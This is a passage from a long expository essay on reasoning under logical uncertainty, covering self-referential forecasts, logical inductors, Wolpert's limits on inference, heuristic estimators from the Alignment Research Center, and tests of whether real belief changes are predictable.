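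The theory can treat thinking as a choice. For example, one option might be to calculate for an hour and then bet, with the reward reduced to account for the hour spent. If a fast program could recognise when calculating is worth the time, the agent would learn to earn at least as much as that program's advice guaranteed. But the agent learns to maximise only the reward of the present decision, so it would treat an hour of thought as wasted if it improved many later decisions but not this one.

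In other respects, the theory has the same limits as logical induction. The agent needs more computing power than the hypotheses it considers and is sure to behave well only in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues hold that no theory could determine how best to use ten hours of computing on any given problem, or at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture, so they require only that an agent learn from a long series of decisions. Their agent estimates the reward of the option it chooses but need not have credences in anything else. They leave open whether a stronger version of their criterion could also imply the kind of coherence that logical inductors have.

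## Forecasts that refer to themselves

Most of the claims so far, such as the claim that publishers will take Ben's novel, are true or false whatever the reasoner believes. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a claim whose truth does depend on the reasoner's beliefs. In their example, a friend with a brain scanner that reads your credences very precisely asks how likely you think this claim is: "At 10 o'clock tomorrow morning, you will give this claim a credence below 80%."

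### A claim that no credence fits

If the scanner reads 60% at ten, the claim is true, and you should have been certain of it. But if you had been certain, the scanner would have read 100% and the claim would have been false. The claim is true if and only if your credence in it is below 80%, so you can't settle on a credence that turns out to be correct.

You can still reduce your error by raising your credence toward 80% without reaching it. At 79% you are wrong by 21 percentage points, and at 79.9% by 20.1, but at 80% you are wrong by 80. There is no best credence, because you can always get a little closer to 80% from below.

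The reflection principle fails here for every value of your future credence. If you suppose that your credence at ten will be 60%, you should now be certain that the claim is true, and if you suppose that it will be 95%, you should be certain that the claim is false. The martingale property can still hold. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that the scanner will read just under 80%, and a 20% chance that it will read exactly 80%. Your credence in the claim is then 80%, and the average of the credences you expect to have is very nearly the same. But you can be coherent at ten only if you are unsure whether your own credence is below 80%, because knowing that would tell you whether the claim was true.

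Your friend doesn't have this problem. If he knows that you always answer 50% when something confuses you, he can be certain that the claim is true, as long as he doesn't tell you.

Changing "below" to "above" produces the opposite problem. A credence of either 100% or 0% would then be correct, and no evidence favours one over the other. The reasoner who adopted whatever credence she predicted had the same problem.

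The surprise examination is one of several similar puzzles about knowledge. A teacher announces that there will be an exam one day next week and that the students won't know on the morning of the exam that it is coming. The students reason that it can't be on Friday, because by then it would be the only day left and they would know. With Friday excluded, it can't be on Thursday either, and so on back to Monday. They conclude that there will be no exam, so they are surprised when the teacher gives it on Wednesday.

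In 1960, David Kaplan and Richard Montague reduced the puzzle to what they called the knower paradox, which concerns the sentence "nobody knows this sentence". If somebody knew it, it would be true, and then nobody would know it. This contradiction shows that nobody knows it, so the sentence is true. But anyone who follows this proof seems to know the sentence.

People can know only what is true, and the knower paradox depends on this. But they can have a high credence in something false, so the scanner's claim leads to no contradiction. You will have some credence at ten, and the claim will be true or false. Credences also make the exam less puzzling. If the students think the five days equally likely, their credence that the exam is today will be 1/5 on Monday, then 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2, and it will reach 1 only on Friday. They should think it 80% likely that the teacher's announcement will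 come true.

### How a logical inductor responds

Gödel showed how to write sentences of arithmetic that refer to themselves. For each day n, let χₙ be a sentence that is provably equivalent to "a logical inductor's credence in χₙ on day n is below p", where p is a fixed fraction between 0 and 1. The inductor's credence in χₙ on day n approaches p as n grows, by a theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call Paradox Resistance. In the scanner's case, p is 0.8.

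The reason is easiest to see from another of their theorems, Introspection, about how well an inductor knows its present credences. Take a sequence of sentences φₙ that a fast program can write down, lower and upper bounds aₙ and bₙ that can depend on the prices in the way a trader's orders do, and a margin δₙ that shrinks to 0. If the credence in φₙ on day n is between the bounds and more than δₙ from either, the inductor gives a credence close to 1 to the claim that it is between them. If it is outside them by more than δₙ, the inductor gives that claim a credence close to 0. These errors shrink to 0 as n grows. The theorem guarantees nothing for credences within δₙ of a bound. An inductor with a credence of 0.73 will in the long run be nearly sure that the credence is between 0.7 and 0.8, but may be unsure whether it is above 0.7299.

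Suppose that on some late day the inductor's credence in χₙ is 0.7. By Introspection, the inductor is nearly certain that this credence is below 0.8. χₙ is exactly this claim, so the inductor's credence in χₙ should be close to 1, not 0.7. If its credence were 0.9, it would be nearly certain that χₙ was false, so its credence should be close to 0. As the margin shrinks, the same argument rules out credences ever closer to 0.8.

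Traders enforce this. A share in χₙ pays $1 if the price on day n is below 80 cents. At 70 cents, a trader can buy a share that is sure to pay $1, and at 90 cents it can sell one that is sure to pay nothing.

This also explains why a trader's orders must vary continuously with the price. Suppose a trader could buy one share at any price below 80 cents and sell one at any price from 80 cents up. It would gain more than 20 cents a day whatever the price was, so no market could satisfy the logical induction criterion. If its orders instead change continuously from buying to selling, there is a price in between at which it doesn't trade, and MarketMaker can set the price there or very close to it.

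The price can't stay at exactly 80 cents, though, because every χₙ would then be false, and a trader could sell a share each day for 80 cents and never pay out. If the price were slightly under 80 cents on 90% of days, a trader that bought a share every day would gain about 10 cents a day on average. If it were slightly under on only 70% of days, a trader that sold a share every day would gain the same amount. So the proportion of days on which the price is under 80 cents must keep returning close to 80%, and no efficient trader can keep profiting from a pattern in those days.

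From some day onwards, the inductor's credence in χₙ on day n is always within 0.01 of 0.8, and a long calculation can check this for any given day. An inductor learns such patterns before the individual cases are proved, so it becomes nearly certain in advance that its credence will be close to 0.8. Its point forecast is therefore very accurate, whereas for a remote digit of pi it would have missed by 0.1 or 0.9. But it can't tell on which side of 0.8 its credence will fall, which determines whether χₙ is true. Someone with a much larger computer could find out by running the inductor's program ahead of time.

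### The exception to Self-Trust

The Self-Trust theorem, which is about deferring to one's later credences, uses a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 just above a threshold. The theorem would be false if it used a sharp condition instead.

Let φₙ be the sentence "my credence in this sentence on day m will be below one half", where day m comes after day n. Suppose that on day n the inductor assigns credence 0.5 to the claim that its credence in φₙ on day m will be at least one half. With a sharp condition, Self-Trust would require it to assign a credence of at least 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the conjunction of this claim and φₙ. But φₙ is false if the claim is true, so the inductor learns to assign that conjunction a credence close to 0.

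A gradual weight avoids this because it barely distinguishes a credence of 0.4999 from one of 0.5001. Suppose the threshold is 0.49 and the weight reaches 1 at 0.495. The later credence will be very close to 0.5, so the weight will be 1 whether that credence is slightly above or slightly below 0.5. The theorem then requires only that the inductor's present credence in φₙ be at least about 0.49, which is satisfied because that credence is about 0.5.

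If the threshold is exactly 0.5, the weight is above 0 only when φₙ is false, so the left side of the inequality is 0. The theorem still holds because the inductor expects its later credence to exceed 0.5 by very little, if at all, so the expected weight also shrinks to 0.

Garrabrant and colleagues think this exception is desirable because the earlier self is, unusually, better placed to judge φₙ than the later one. If the inductor supposes that its later credence will be exactly 0.5, it can conclude that φₙ is false. Its later self can't use the same information, because if it became certain that φₙ was false, its credence would be 0 and φₙ would be true.

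### Credences that describe themselves

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a language able to express arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences, because it would then contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true". *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which later developed logical induction, announced a way to avoid this problem for credences. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had proved that a language can contain a symbol for a coherent reasoner's credences in the language's own sentences, and that those credences can describe themselves with an arbitrarily small error.

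Their condition is that for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

A reasoner with a credence of 0.7 in φ is thus certain that this credence is between 0.69999 and 0.70001, but need not be certain that it is exactly 0.7. For the scanner's sentence, the argument from Introspection now works without any margin, so the credence must be exactly 0.8. This makes the sentence false, but the reasoner can't tell. It has a credence of 0.8 that its own credence is a tiny amount below 0.8.

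The proof uses a fixed-point theorem, as MarketMaker does, but it gives no way to calculate the credences. Because the credences are coherent, no program could calculate them if they include certainty about the axioms of Peano arithmetic. A logical inductor is computable, but its beliefs about itself always contain some error.

These self-describing credences also have a surprising consequence, which *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* derives from the sentence "my credence in this sentence is below 1". If the reasoner's credence in the sentence were below 1, the reasoner would be certain of that and so certain of the sentence, which is a contradiction. Its credence must therefore be 1. The reasoner is then certain that its credence is below 1, which is false. It is also certain that its credence is above 0.9, 0.99 and so on, so it believes that its credence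 falls short of 1 by a positive amount smaller than 1/10, 1/100 and every other such fraction.

If such an amount existed, there would have to be a whole number larger than every ordinary whole number (0, 1, 2 and so on). The reasoner must therefore give credence 0 to the claim that the ordinary whole numbers are the only ones. It has almost no error about its own credences only because it is certain of something false about arithmetic.

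We can state the condition from outside, as a fact about the reasoner's credences. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that the reasoner itself can't give positive credence to the claim that it both is coherent and satisfies a version of the condition stated in its own language.

One can also deny that every sentence needs a definite credence. The theory in *How to express self-referential probability* may determine only that a sentence's probability is between 0 and 1, inclusive. This avoids the paradox but leaves no definite credence to forecast. Van Fraassen's completely vague opinion about last year's spaghetti had the same drawback.

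### Doing the opposite of the forecast

A forecast can be bound to fail even without a scanner or a strange sentence. Anyone can write down which hand she will raise in a minute and then raise the other one, which makes the forecast wrong whichever hand she wrote down.

A machine can do the same to any forecasting program. Let F be a program that reads another program's text and forecasts whether that program will print 0 or 1. Let Q be a program that runs F on Q's own text, waits for the forecast and prints the other digit. Q can use its own text because of a theorem of Stephen Kleene's. As *Fixed-point tile sets and their applications* (2009) explains, one can write a program as if one already had its full text. So F either gets Q wrong or never produces a forecast, much as Putnam's sequence defeats any computable predictor.

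Q is deterministic, and a second program can forecast it perfectly by running F and reversing the answer. This is why it matters to distinguish determinism from predictability, as *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016) does.

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proves a version of this result that doesn't mention programs. His "inference device" is anything set up to answer a yes-or-no question about the world, such as a computer running a simulation or a person consulting her memory. For each possible history u of the world, X(u) is the device's setup, including the question, and Y(u) is its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no. The device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees that the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value.

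No device can infer its own answer. To do so, it would need a setup that guaranteed a correct answer to "Will your answer be no?". The answer would have to be yes exactly when it was no, so that

Y(u) = −Y(u),

which is impossible when Y(u) is 1 or −1.

The result doesn't depend on the speed of the device or the laws of physics. It holds even if somebody has put the correct answer into the device's program, and even if the device answers after the event. According to *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), it also holds if the universe has only finitely many possible states.

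Wolpert also proves that two devices can't infer each other if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. If they could, John could set his device to give the same answer as Mary's while Mary set hers to give the opposite answer to John's, and the two answers would have to be both the same and different.

This can limit a person's forecasts of her later answers. On Tuesday she can infer her Monday answer by looking it up in her notebook. So if nothing she does on Monday restricts which question she asks on Tuesday, she can't infer her Tuesday answer on Monday, because she could later read her prediction and do the opposite.

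The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was not very impressed by Wolpert's theorem. In Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, he said it had always seemed obvious to him that being part of the universe limits one's predictions about it, and he doubted that Laplace, who imagined an intellect able to calculate the whole future, would have disagreed. He did think it useful to spell out the assumptions, and that seems to be the theorem's main contribution, since it shows that the limit doesn't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or slow computers. The limit is also narrow. Wolpert proves that for any given quantity, some possible device can infer it, and a device that can't foresee its own answer may still predict the weather with perfect reliability.

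A forecast can also be correct even when people react to it. Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast f of a candidate's share of the vote, and some of her supporters stay at home when she looks safe, so that her actual share is 0.7 − 0.25f. A forecast of 56% is correct, because 0.7 − 0.25 × 0.56 = 0.56. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a correct forecast exists whenever the reaction is continuous. Q and the scanner's claim have no correct forecast because they jump from one outcome to the other. Wolpert rejects the older argument that a prediction can't account for the effect of someone learning it, since engineers already have methods for calculating such effects.

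### Simulating oneself

Even a reasoner that doesn't try to defy its own forecasts may be unable to make them exact by simulating its own thinking. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) argues that a computer can't simulate a world that contains it, because the simulated world would contain a computer running the same simulation, which would contain another, and so on without end.

Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, uses Kleene's theorem to prove that a universe can, without contradiction, contain a simulation of itself if a program can calculate how the universe develops and the universe can contain a computer able to run any program. How long the simulation takes is a separate question.

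Suppose a reasoner starts simulating itself at its first step and needs ten steps to simulate each one. After 1,000 steps, it has simulated its first 100. In those 100 steps it simulated its first ten, and in those ten, its first one. The nesting doesn't cause an infinite regress because each inner simulation is further behind. But the reasoner has learned only what it was doing up to 900 steps ago. Even if it needed just one step to simulate each step, it would keep pace with itself but never get ahead.

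To forecast a program's output before the program finishes, a reasoner needs a shortcut, and no shortcut works for every program. Suppose F could always forecast what a program would print within T steps, using fewer than half of T steps. Let Q be a program that runs F on Q itself and prints the opposite of the forecast. Q takes only slightly longer than F, so it would finish within T steps and the forecast would be wrong. This rules out a general method, but particular shortcuts are common. For example, a reasoner can tell that a column of even numbers has an even total without adding it up.

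Limited memory is a further obstacle for a bounded reasoner. Kleene's theorem assumes that a program never runs out of memory, and Wolpert imagines a laptop whose memory can be extended as needed. A reasoner with a fixed memory would usually run out of room, because it would have to store the entire memory of its simulated copy as well as its own intermediate work.

Outside help can overcome limits of time and memory, but it can't resolve a contradiction. Suppose the customer will compute a digit of pi tonight, and the friend with the scanner also has an exact copy of her and an enormous computer. He can run the copy in a second and tell her that by tomorrow she will be certain the digit is a 7. If she believes him, she becomes certain sooner, and his forecast is still right.

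He can't do this for the claim about 10 o'clock. If he tells her that her credence will be below 80% and she believes him, her credence in the claim will rise to 100%. If he tells her that it will be 80% or more and she believes him, it will fall to 0%. Either forecast would be wrong once she believed it, so he has to keep his forecast from her, for example in a sealed envelope.

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, conflates different kinds of limit. He claims that no reasoning program can calculate, for every chaotic environment, how far ahead it can predict accurately. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially, so imprecise measurement limits how far ahead forecasts are useful. If the errors double every day and start at a thousandth of the largest tolerable error, it is easy to calculate that forecasts are useful for about ten days.

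Ganguly offers only a sketch of a proof that the limit can't be calculated in general. He connects the problem to Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will finish, but he doesn't show that a solution to one problem would solve the other. He also relies on Gödel's theorem that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency, but the theorem doesn't imply that the system can't verify its forecasts. Even a complete proof would concern forecasts of chaotic systems, not a reasoner's forecasts of its own credences.

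Turing's result applies directly to a reasoner that wonders whether its search for a proof will ever end. No program can answer every such question correctly, but a logical inductor can still have sensible credences about them. If the axioms don't prove that a search is endless, the inductor never becomes certain that it is. But if a fast program can write down a sequence of endless searches, and a program can calculate a deadline for each, then the inductor's credence on day n that the nth search will end by its deadline approaches 0 as n grows, however remote the deadlines are.

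## Estimators that should not foresee their own errors

A logical inductor gives weight to the traders that have made money, whatever their reasons for trading. Mathematicians also form estimates by reasoning about a quantity without proving anything, and they revise an estimate when someone points out a connection they had overlooked.

Among a million consecutive numbers near e¹⁰⁰, which has 44 digits, about one in 100 is prime. If the chance that n + 2 is prime didn't depend on whether n is, one number in 10,000 would start a pair of twin primes, giving about 100 pairs. But if n is prime it is odd, so n + 2 is odd too, and odd numbers are prime twice as often as numbers in general. That doubles the estimate to 200. The chance that 3 divides neither n nor n + 2 is 1/3, whereas independence would make it 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, so the estimate falls by a quarter, to 150. The same correction for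 5 lowers it to about 141, and the corrections for all larger primes bring it to about 132.

A computer could count the twin prime pairs in this one stretch of numbers. But nobody has proved that such estimates stay roughly right however large the numbers get, and a proof would settle the twin prime conjecture.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) is named after the assumption behind the figure of 100. Unless one knows something about how X and Y are related, one estimates the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y. The paper introduces the heuristic estimator, a hypothetical algorithm that would make such estimates from the arguments it is given.

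### Adding up digits

A heuristic estimator G takes an expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns an estimate of Y, written G(Y | Π). *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) compares it to a program that checks proofs but doesn't search for them, because the estimator uses only the arguments it receives. If those arguments prove that Y lies between two bounds, the estimate must lie there too. The estimate of a sum must equal the sum of the estimates. These rules don't require logical omniscience, because although the estimate of 2 must be 2, the estimate of 2 × 2 needn't be 4 until the estimator receives an argument that computes the product.

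The main example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, each digit seems equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Given a proof that the sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5, the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Proofs for the other digits follow in order.

| Last square root computed | Sum of digits so far | Estimate of the total |
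|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 90 |
| √101 | 5 | 90.5 |
| √102 | 9 | 90 |
| √103 | 10 | 86.5 |
| √104 | 19 | 91 |
| √110 | 37 | 82 |
| √115 | 63 | 85.5 |
| √120 | 78 | 78 |

The true total is 12 below the first estimate. An error of this size is unsurprising because the sum of twenty random digits has a standard deviation of about 13.

An argument can also narrow down a digit without fully determining it. Suppose it shows that √101 is between 10.049875 and 10.049879. The sixth decimal is then 5, 6, 7 or 8, with an average of 6.5, and the estimate of the total rises from 90 to 92. When a full proof shows that the digit is 5, the estimate falls to 90.5.

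### Errors the estimator could have foreseen

Christiano and colleagues propose that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In the twin prime estimate, for example, every correction after the one for 2 lowers the figure. A mathematician who has seen an argument for this should lower her estimate from 150 to 132 before anyone mentions 5.

They call one formal version of the principle iterated estimation. If Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π, then

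G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The inner G is the estimate that the larger set of arguments would produce, and the outer G is a forecast of that estimate from the smaller set. The forecast must equal the current estimate, which is the martingale property with arguments in place of evidence.

In the example, the estimate after the proof about √101 will be 85.5 plus the digit. Before the proof, the ten possible values run from 85.5 to 94.5 and average 90, as the rule requires. Once the digit turns out to be 5, the possible values after the next proof run from 86 to 95 and average 90.5, the new current estimate. Like the doctor's forecast of 0.3, the original estimate of 90 is the correct average of the possible next estimates but cannot equal any of them, because no digit is 4.5.

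Iterated estimation rules out an estimator that starts at 100 while forecasting that the first proof will leave it at 90, but allows one that guesses 9 for every digit, starts at 180 and forecasts that it will stay there. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update*, a summary from the organisation behind the paper, describes the property as mainly a condition of soundness, which keeps estimates consistent with each other but doesn't make them good.

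Requiring an estimate to equal the average of its expected later values also allows some overreactions. Suppose an estimator moves its estimate twice as far as it should when it learns a digit of √101. If the digit is 9, the estimate rises from 90 to 99 instead of 94.5, and if it is 0, the estimate falls to 81 instead of 85.5. The later estimates still average 90, so the original forecast meets the requirement. But anyone who knows the digit can predict the error, because the new estimate is too high after a high digit and too low after a low one.

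A further property, error orthogonality, excludes this. For any expressions X and Y, and any sets Π₁ and Π₂ that are both part of Π,

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y. The second is an estimate of something else, based on arguments that the estimate of Y already takes into account. The property is that the two are uncorrelated according to the estimator, given Π₂. Let X be the digit of √101, let Π and Π₁ contain only its proof, and let Π₂ be empty. For the overreacting estimator, the product averages −8.25 over the ten possible digits. For the original estimator, it averages 0, because the digit of √101 gives no information about the other nineteen.

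This test is fair only if the estimate of Y uses the arguments in Π₁ and Π₂. An estimator given no proofs puts the total at 90, and one given the proof for √101 estimates that 90 is half a unit too low. The estimate of 90 wasn't defective, because it used everything available at the time.

Neither property covers arguments chosen to mislead. Nine of the twenty digits are 5 or more, and they sum to 60. If the estimator receives proofs of only those nine digits, it estimates 4.5 for each of the other eleven, for a total of 109.5. Someone who realised that the proofs covered all the high digits would estimate 2 for each of the rest, for a total of 82, much closer to the true 78. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether the estimator should detect such selection or whether whoever supplies the arguments should be responsible for their quality.

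### Satisfying the rule by a trick

An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation without forecasting anything. It could check whether the expression it is estimating is one of its own estimates from a larger set of arguments, and if so return its current estimate of the same quantity. A person could do the same by answering every question about her future opinion with her present one. Christiano and colleagues want the property to follow from how the estimator handles expressions in general. They don't know whether the trick would still work for an estimator that must also respect proofs and add estimates correctly.

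The property also helps little in designing an estimator. Even the simplest equation it yields contains the estimator's own code, so a designer can hardly use it before writing that code. Rules about simple inputs, such as the one about sums, are easier to apply, but they aren't enough by themselves. An algorithm by Eric Neyman, one of the paper's authors, satisfies the rules about sums and proofs for a class of logical circuits, but its estimates change when it receives arguments with no useful information.

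The forecast itself is awkward because the expression for "the estimate after the proof about √101" includes the text of that proof. The estimator could run its own program on the expression and get 90.5, but iterated estimation requires the answer 90. Watson had a similar problem when he couldn't consult a forecast about a sentence without attending to the sentence. Christiano and colleagues reply that the estimator should use only the arguments it has been given and not try to anticipate the effect of others, because combining arguments is already difficult enough.

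### Errors averaged over many problems

They tried using actual errors, averaged over a distribution of problems, to avoid an estimator that estimates itself. A single problem would not work because, as MacFie (2017) points out in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, the best answer to one mathematical question is the truth, which a program could have built in. Judging a program by its worst answer would again favour a credence of 1/2 in everything, unless the program could solve the problem exactly.

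Let f be an estimator and X any quantity that depends on the problem. Christiano and colleagues call f X-accurate if

average of (Y − f) × X = 0

over the distribution. If X is always 1, this means that the errors average out to 0. If X is f itself, it means that the errors are uncorrelated with the estimates, and f is then self-accurate. An X-accurate estimator is one that nobody can improve, as measured by average squared error, by adding some multiple of X to it.

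They illustrate this with expressions of the form 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator 3b has the right average and is self-accurate. It isn't a-accurate, because its error is 2a and the average of 2a × a is 2 rather than 0. Adding 2a to the estimator removes the error.

Linear regression, the standard statistical method for combining predictors, seems to be a general solution. It produces a weighted sum whose errors are uncorrelated with each predictor and with the sum itself. An estimator could therefore calculate an estimate from each argument and combine these estimates by regression, provided it can work out the weights.

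### Two arguments that overlap

Working out the weights can be extremely hard even for two arguments. Consider some random numbers that follow a joint normal distribution, each with an average of 0. The task is to calculate the average of their product. For four of them it is

C₁₂C₃₄ + C₁₃C₂₄ + C₁₄C₂₃,

where C₁₂ is the covariance of the first two numbers (here, the average of their product), and so on. There is one term for each way of dividing the four into pairs. For 100 numbers there are about 2.7 × 10⁷⁸ terms.

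An argument can cover part of this sum, such as only the terms that pair numbers 1 to 4 among themselves, 5 to 8 among themselves, and so on. There are 3²⁵ of these terms, or about 850 billion, but their total is the product of 25 sums of three terms each, so a computer can find it almost instantly. In the distribution that Christiano and colleagues use, the covariances are independent and average 0, so the estimator can count the terms the argument leaves out as 0.

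Suppose two arguments each cover 100 terms. The estimator should add their totals if they have no terms in common and average them if they cover the same terms. If they share 50 terms, regression gives each a weight of 2/3. The weights depend on the overlap, so the estimator has to count the shared terms.

Christiano and colleagues prove that this counting problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the rows of a truth table that make a set of statements true. Their proof starts from statements such as "A or B or not C" and builds two partial sums. One has a term for every row of the truth table, and the other has a term for every way of making each statement true separately, without checking that A has the same value in every statement. The terms that the two sums share correspond to the rows that make all the statements true, so a fast way of counting the shared terms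 would also solve the satisfiability problem.

The proof covers only estimators that take a weighted sum of the two totals. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no efficient method of any kind would be accurate in every case. Their approximate method picks random terms from one partial sum and checks how many belong to the other. It is efficient when the arguments don't overlap too closely, but it can take exponentially long if, for instance, two enormous partial sums differ by a single term. They think a standard variant of regression would avoid the delay but lose self-accuracy.

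### Assigning workers to jobs

The other test case, the permanent of a matrix, is also #P-hard to calculate, and it suggests that accuracy is the wrong goal even where it is achievable. Each way of choosing one entry from every row of a square table of numbers, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen entries. The permanent is the sum of these products. If every entry is 0 or 1, the permanent can count the ways to give each worker a different job she can do.

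Suppose there are three workers and three jobs. One worker can do all the jobs, another can do the first two, and the last can do only the first. There is just one way to assign them. Three arguments that presume independence give different estimates:

- There are six ways to hand out the jobs. The workers can do 3/3, 2/3 and 1/3 of the jobs, so the estimate is 6 × 1 × 2/3 × 1/3, or about 1.33.
- The same calculation by job also gives 1.33, since three, two and one of the workers can do the respective jobs.
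- Six of the nine combinations of worker and job are possible. Ignoring which worker and which job they involve, the estimate is 6 × (2/3)³, or about 1.78.

A natural way to combine them is to start with the crude 1.78 and correct it once for workers and once for jobs. Each correction multiplies the estimate by 1.33/1.78, or 3/4, so the result is 1, which happens to be exactly right.

This method isn't accurate in the formal sense over any natural distribution that Christiano and colleagues know of. Regression is accurate over tables of normally distributed random numbers, but it can give absurd answers. If only one worker can do any of the three jobs, and that worker can do just one of them, the estimates by worker and by job are 0 and the crude one is slightly above 0. Regression subtracts a multiple of the crude estimate, so its estimate of the number of possible assignments is slightly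 below 0. One could patch it to return some fixed positive number whenever no entry is negative, but its output in those cases would then not depend on any of the three arguments.

Christiano and colleagues conclude that accuracy is not an adequate substitute for iterated estimation and error orthogonality. Their most general objection is that the distribution of problems is arbitrary. They still think some formal version of the principle should hold, but they have not found one that satisfies them.

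### What the hardness result rules out

The hardness result doesn't show that an efficient reasoner must be able to foresee its own errors. Accuracy requires that errors be uncorrelated with the predictors, whether or not the reasoner could discover a correlation. The original principle rules out only errors that the estimator itself can predict. A reasoner that can't count the terms two arguments share may give them the wrong weights, and its errors will then be correlated with the arguments. But it would need the same count to work out how they are correlated, so it can't foresee those errors.

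The result does count against the stronger hope that a bounded reasoner could combine any two arguments it understood without leaving a pattern in its errors that anyone could find. Someone with more computing power could count the overlap between the arguments and predict the direction of some of the reasoner's errors, just as the friend with the enormous computer could predict who would win at chess.

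Logical inductors exist, but their guarantee is weaker than iterated estimation because it holds only in the long run and over sequences of sentences. Iterated estimation would hold exactly and immediately for a single expression, so it would apply to a mathematician's current estimates about twin primes. An estimator could also measure how much Zhang's result on prime gaps should change those estimates, by comparing them with and without his argument. Nobody has yet found an estimator that does this in a reasonable way.

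The inductor and the estimator also differ in what they learn from. Christiano and colleagues describe the inductor's reasoning as inductive, since it relies on algorithms that have done well so far, and their own aim as deductive. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates how strict the deductive aim is. Suppose a program takes strings of n zeros and ones as input, and a rough argument suggests that its average output is 0. The estimator runs the program on a hundred inputs, and every output is 1. It should then estimate the average as 100/2ⁿ, because it has seen no argument that connects the hundred inputs with the rest, whereas someone relying on samples would conclude that the average is close to 1.

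Most people would expect that estimate to rise once someone explained why the hundred outputs were all 1. The Center believes that a short explanation exists if the output is always 1, but the estimator can't answer 1 until it receives that explanation. Its errors are therefore unpredictable only to a reasoner that draws no conclusions from samples. This makes the estimator a poor model of a mathematician, who may reasonably grow more confident of Goldbach's conjecture as she checks more cases.

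### Competing with random samples

The Center's later work has a more concrete goal, drawn from AI safety. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes the problem of estimating the chance of a catastrophic failure too rare to appear in random tests. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a failure that requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ samples to estimate its probability. Anyone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million samples in all, and multiply the results.

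The Center conjectures that for any neural network, some explanation not much longer than the network itself would let an estimator calculate the network's average outputs at least as well as random sampling does in the same time. To exclude explanations that simply state the answer, the conjecture requires the estimator to answer a randomly chosen question about the network, and measures its squared error over all such questions.

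The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports progress on problems that involve no trained network. Its algorithms build up a long product one factor at a time, and after each step they keep only the information most useful for estimating the final average. They roughly match or beat random sampling at counting the rows that satisfy randomly chosen statements like "A or B or not C". This is consistent with the hardness results, which concern exact answers to the worst cases. The algorithms are still further behind on random permanents.

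Matching the accuracy of sampling would limit the size of an estimator's errors without making them unpredictable. An estimator could stay within the limit and still be slightly too high every time.

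## Tests of whether real belief changes can be predicted

If an estimator is always slightly too high, a long enough record will show its estimates drifting down. Researchers have looked for such patterns in the credences of people, betting markets and language models. They pool many records and test whether something known at the time, usually the credence itself, would have helped predict the next change. This is an indirect test of the martingale property, which concerns an average over many possible futures, while each record contains only one.

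The simplest test is whether changes in credence average out to 0. But this misses people whose credences are too extreme in both directions, because the high ones tend to fall, the low ones tend to rise, and the changes cancel out.

### Movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a test that detects such people. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in a credence, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the credence. Uncertainty is therefore 0.25 at a credence of 1/2 and 0 at certainty. For a coherent reasoner, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

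To see why, suppose a credence changes from p to q. Multiplying out the brackets shows that the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The reasoner already knows p, and by the martingale property she expects q to equal p on average, so the expected value of the right side is 0. The same is true of every later step, and therefore of the total.

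For example, someone about to watch two tosses of a fair coin has credence 1/4 that both will land heads. If the first lands heads, her credence rises to 1/2 and then goes to 1 or 0, so the movement is 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. If the first lands tails, her credence drops to 0 and stays there, so the movement is 1/16. The average is 3/16, which is also her initial uncertainty, 1/4 × 3/4.

Augenblick and Rabin imagine a woman called Abigail, whose credence that the Republicans will win an election goes from 35% to 54%, then to 78%, then down to 44%.

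| Change | Squared change | Fall in p(1 − p) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% to 54% | 0.0361 | −0.0209 | 0.0570 |
| 54% to 78% | 0.0576 | 0.0768 | −0.0192 |
| 78% to 44% | 0.1156 | −0.0748 | 0.1904 |
| Total | 0.2093 | −0.0189 | 0.2282 |

Abigail has changed her mind a good deal and is slightly less certain than when she started. Three changes prove little, since a coherent person could have had the same run of news. But a coherent person couldn't plausibly go on like this for long. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a coherent credence starting at 50% has at most a 5% chance of moving more than 2.69 in total, and their calculations suggest that the true limit is about 1.31. Eleven or twelve swings as large as Abigail's last one would add up to 1.31.

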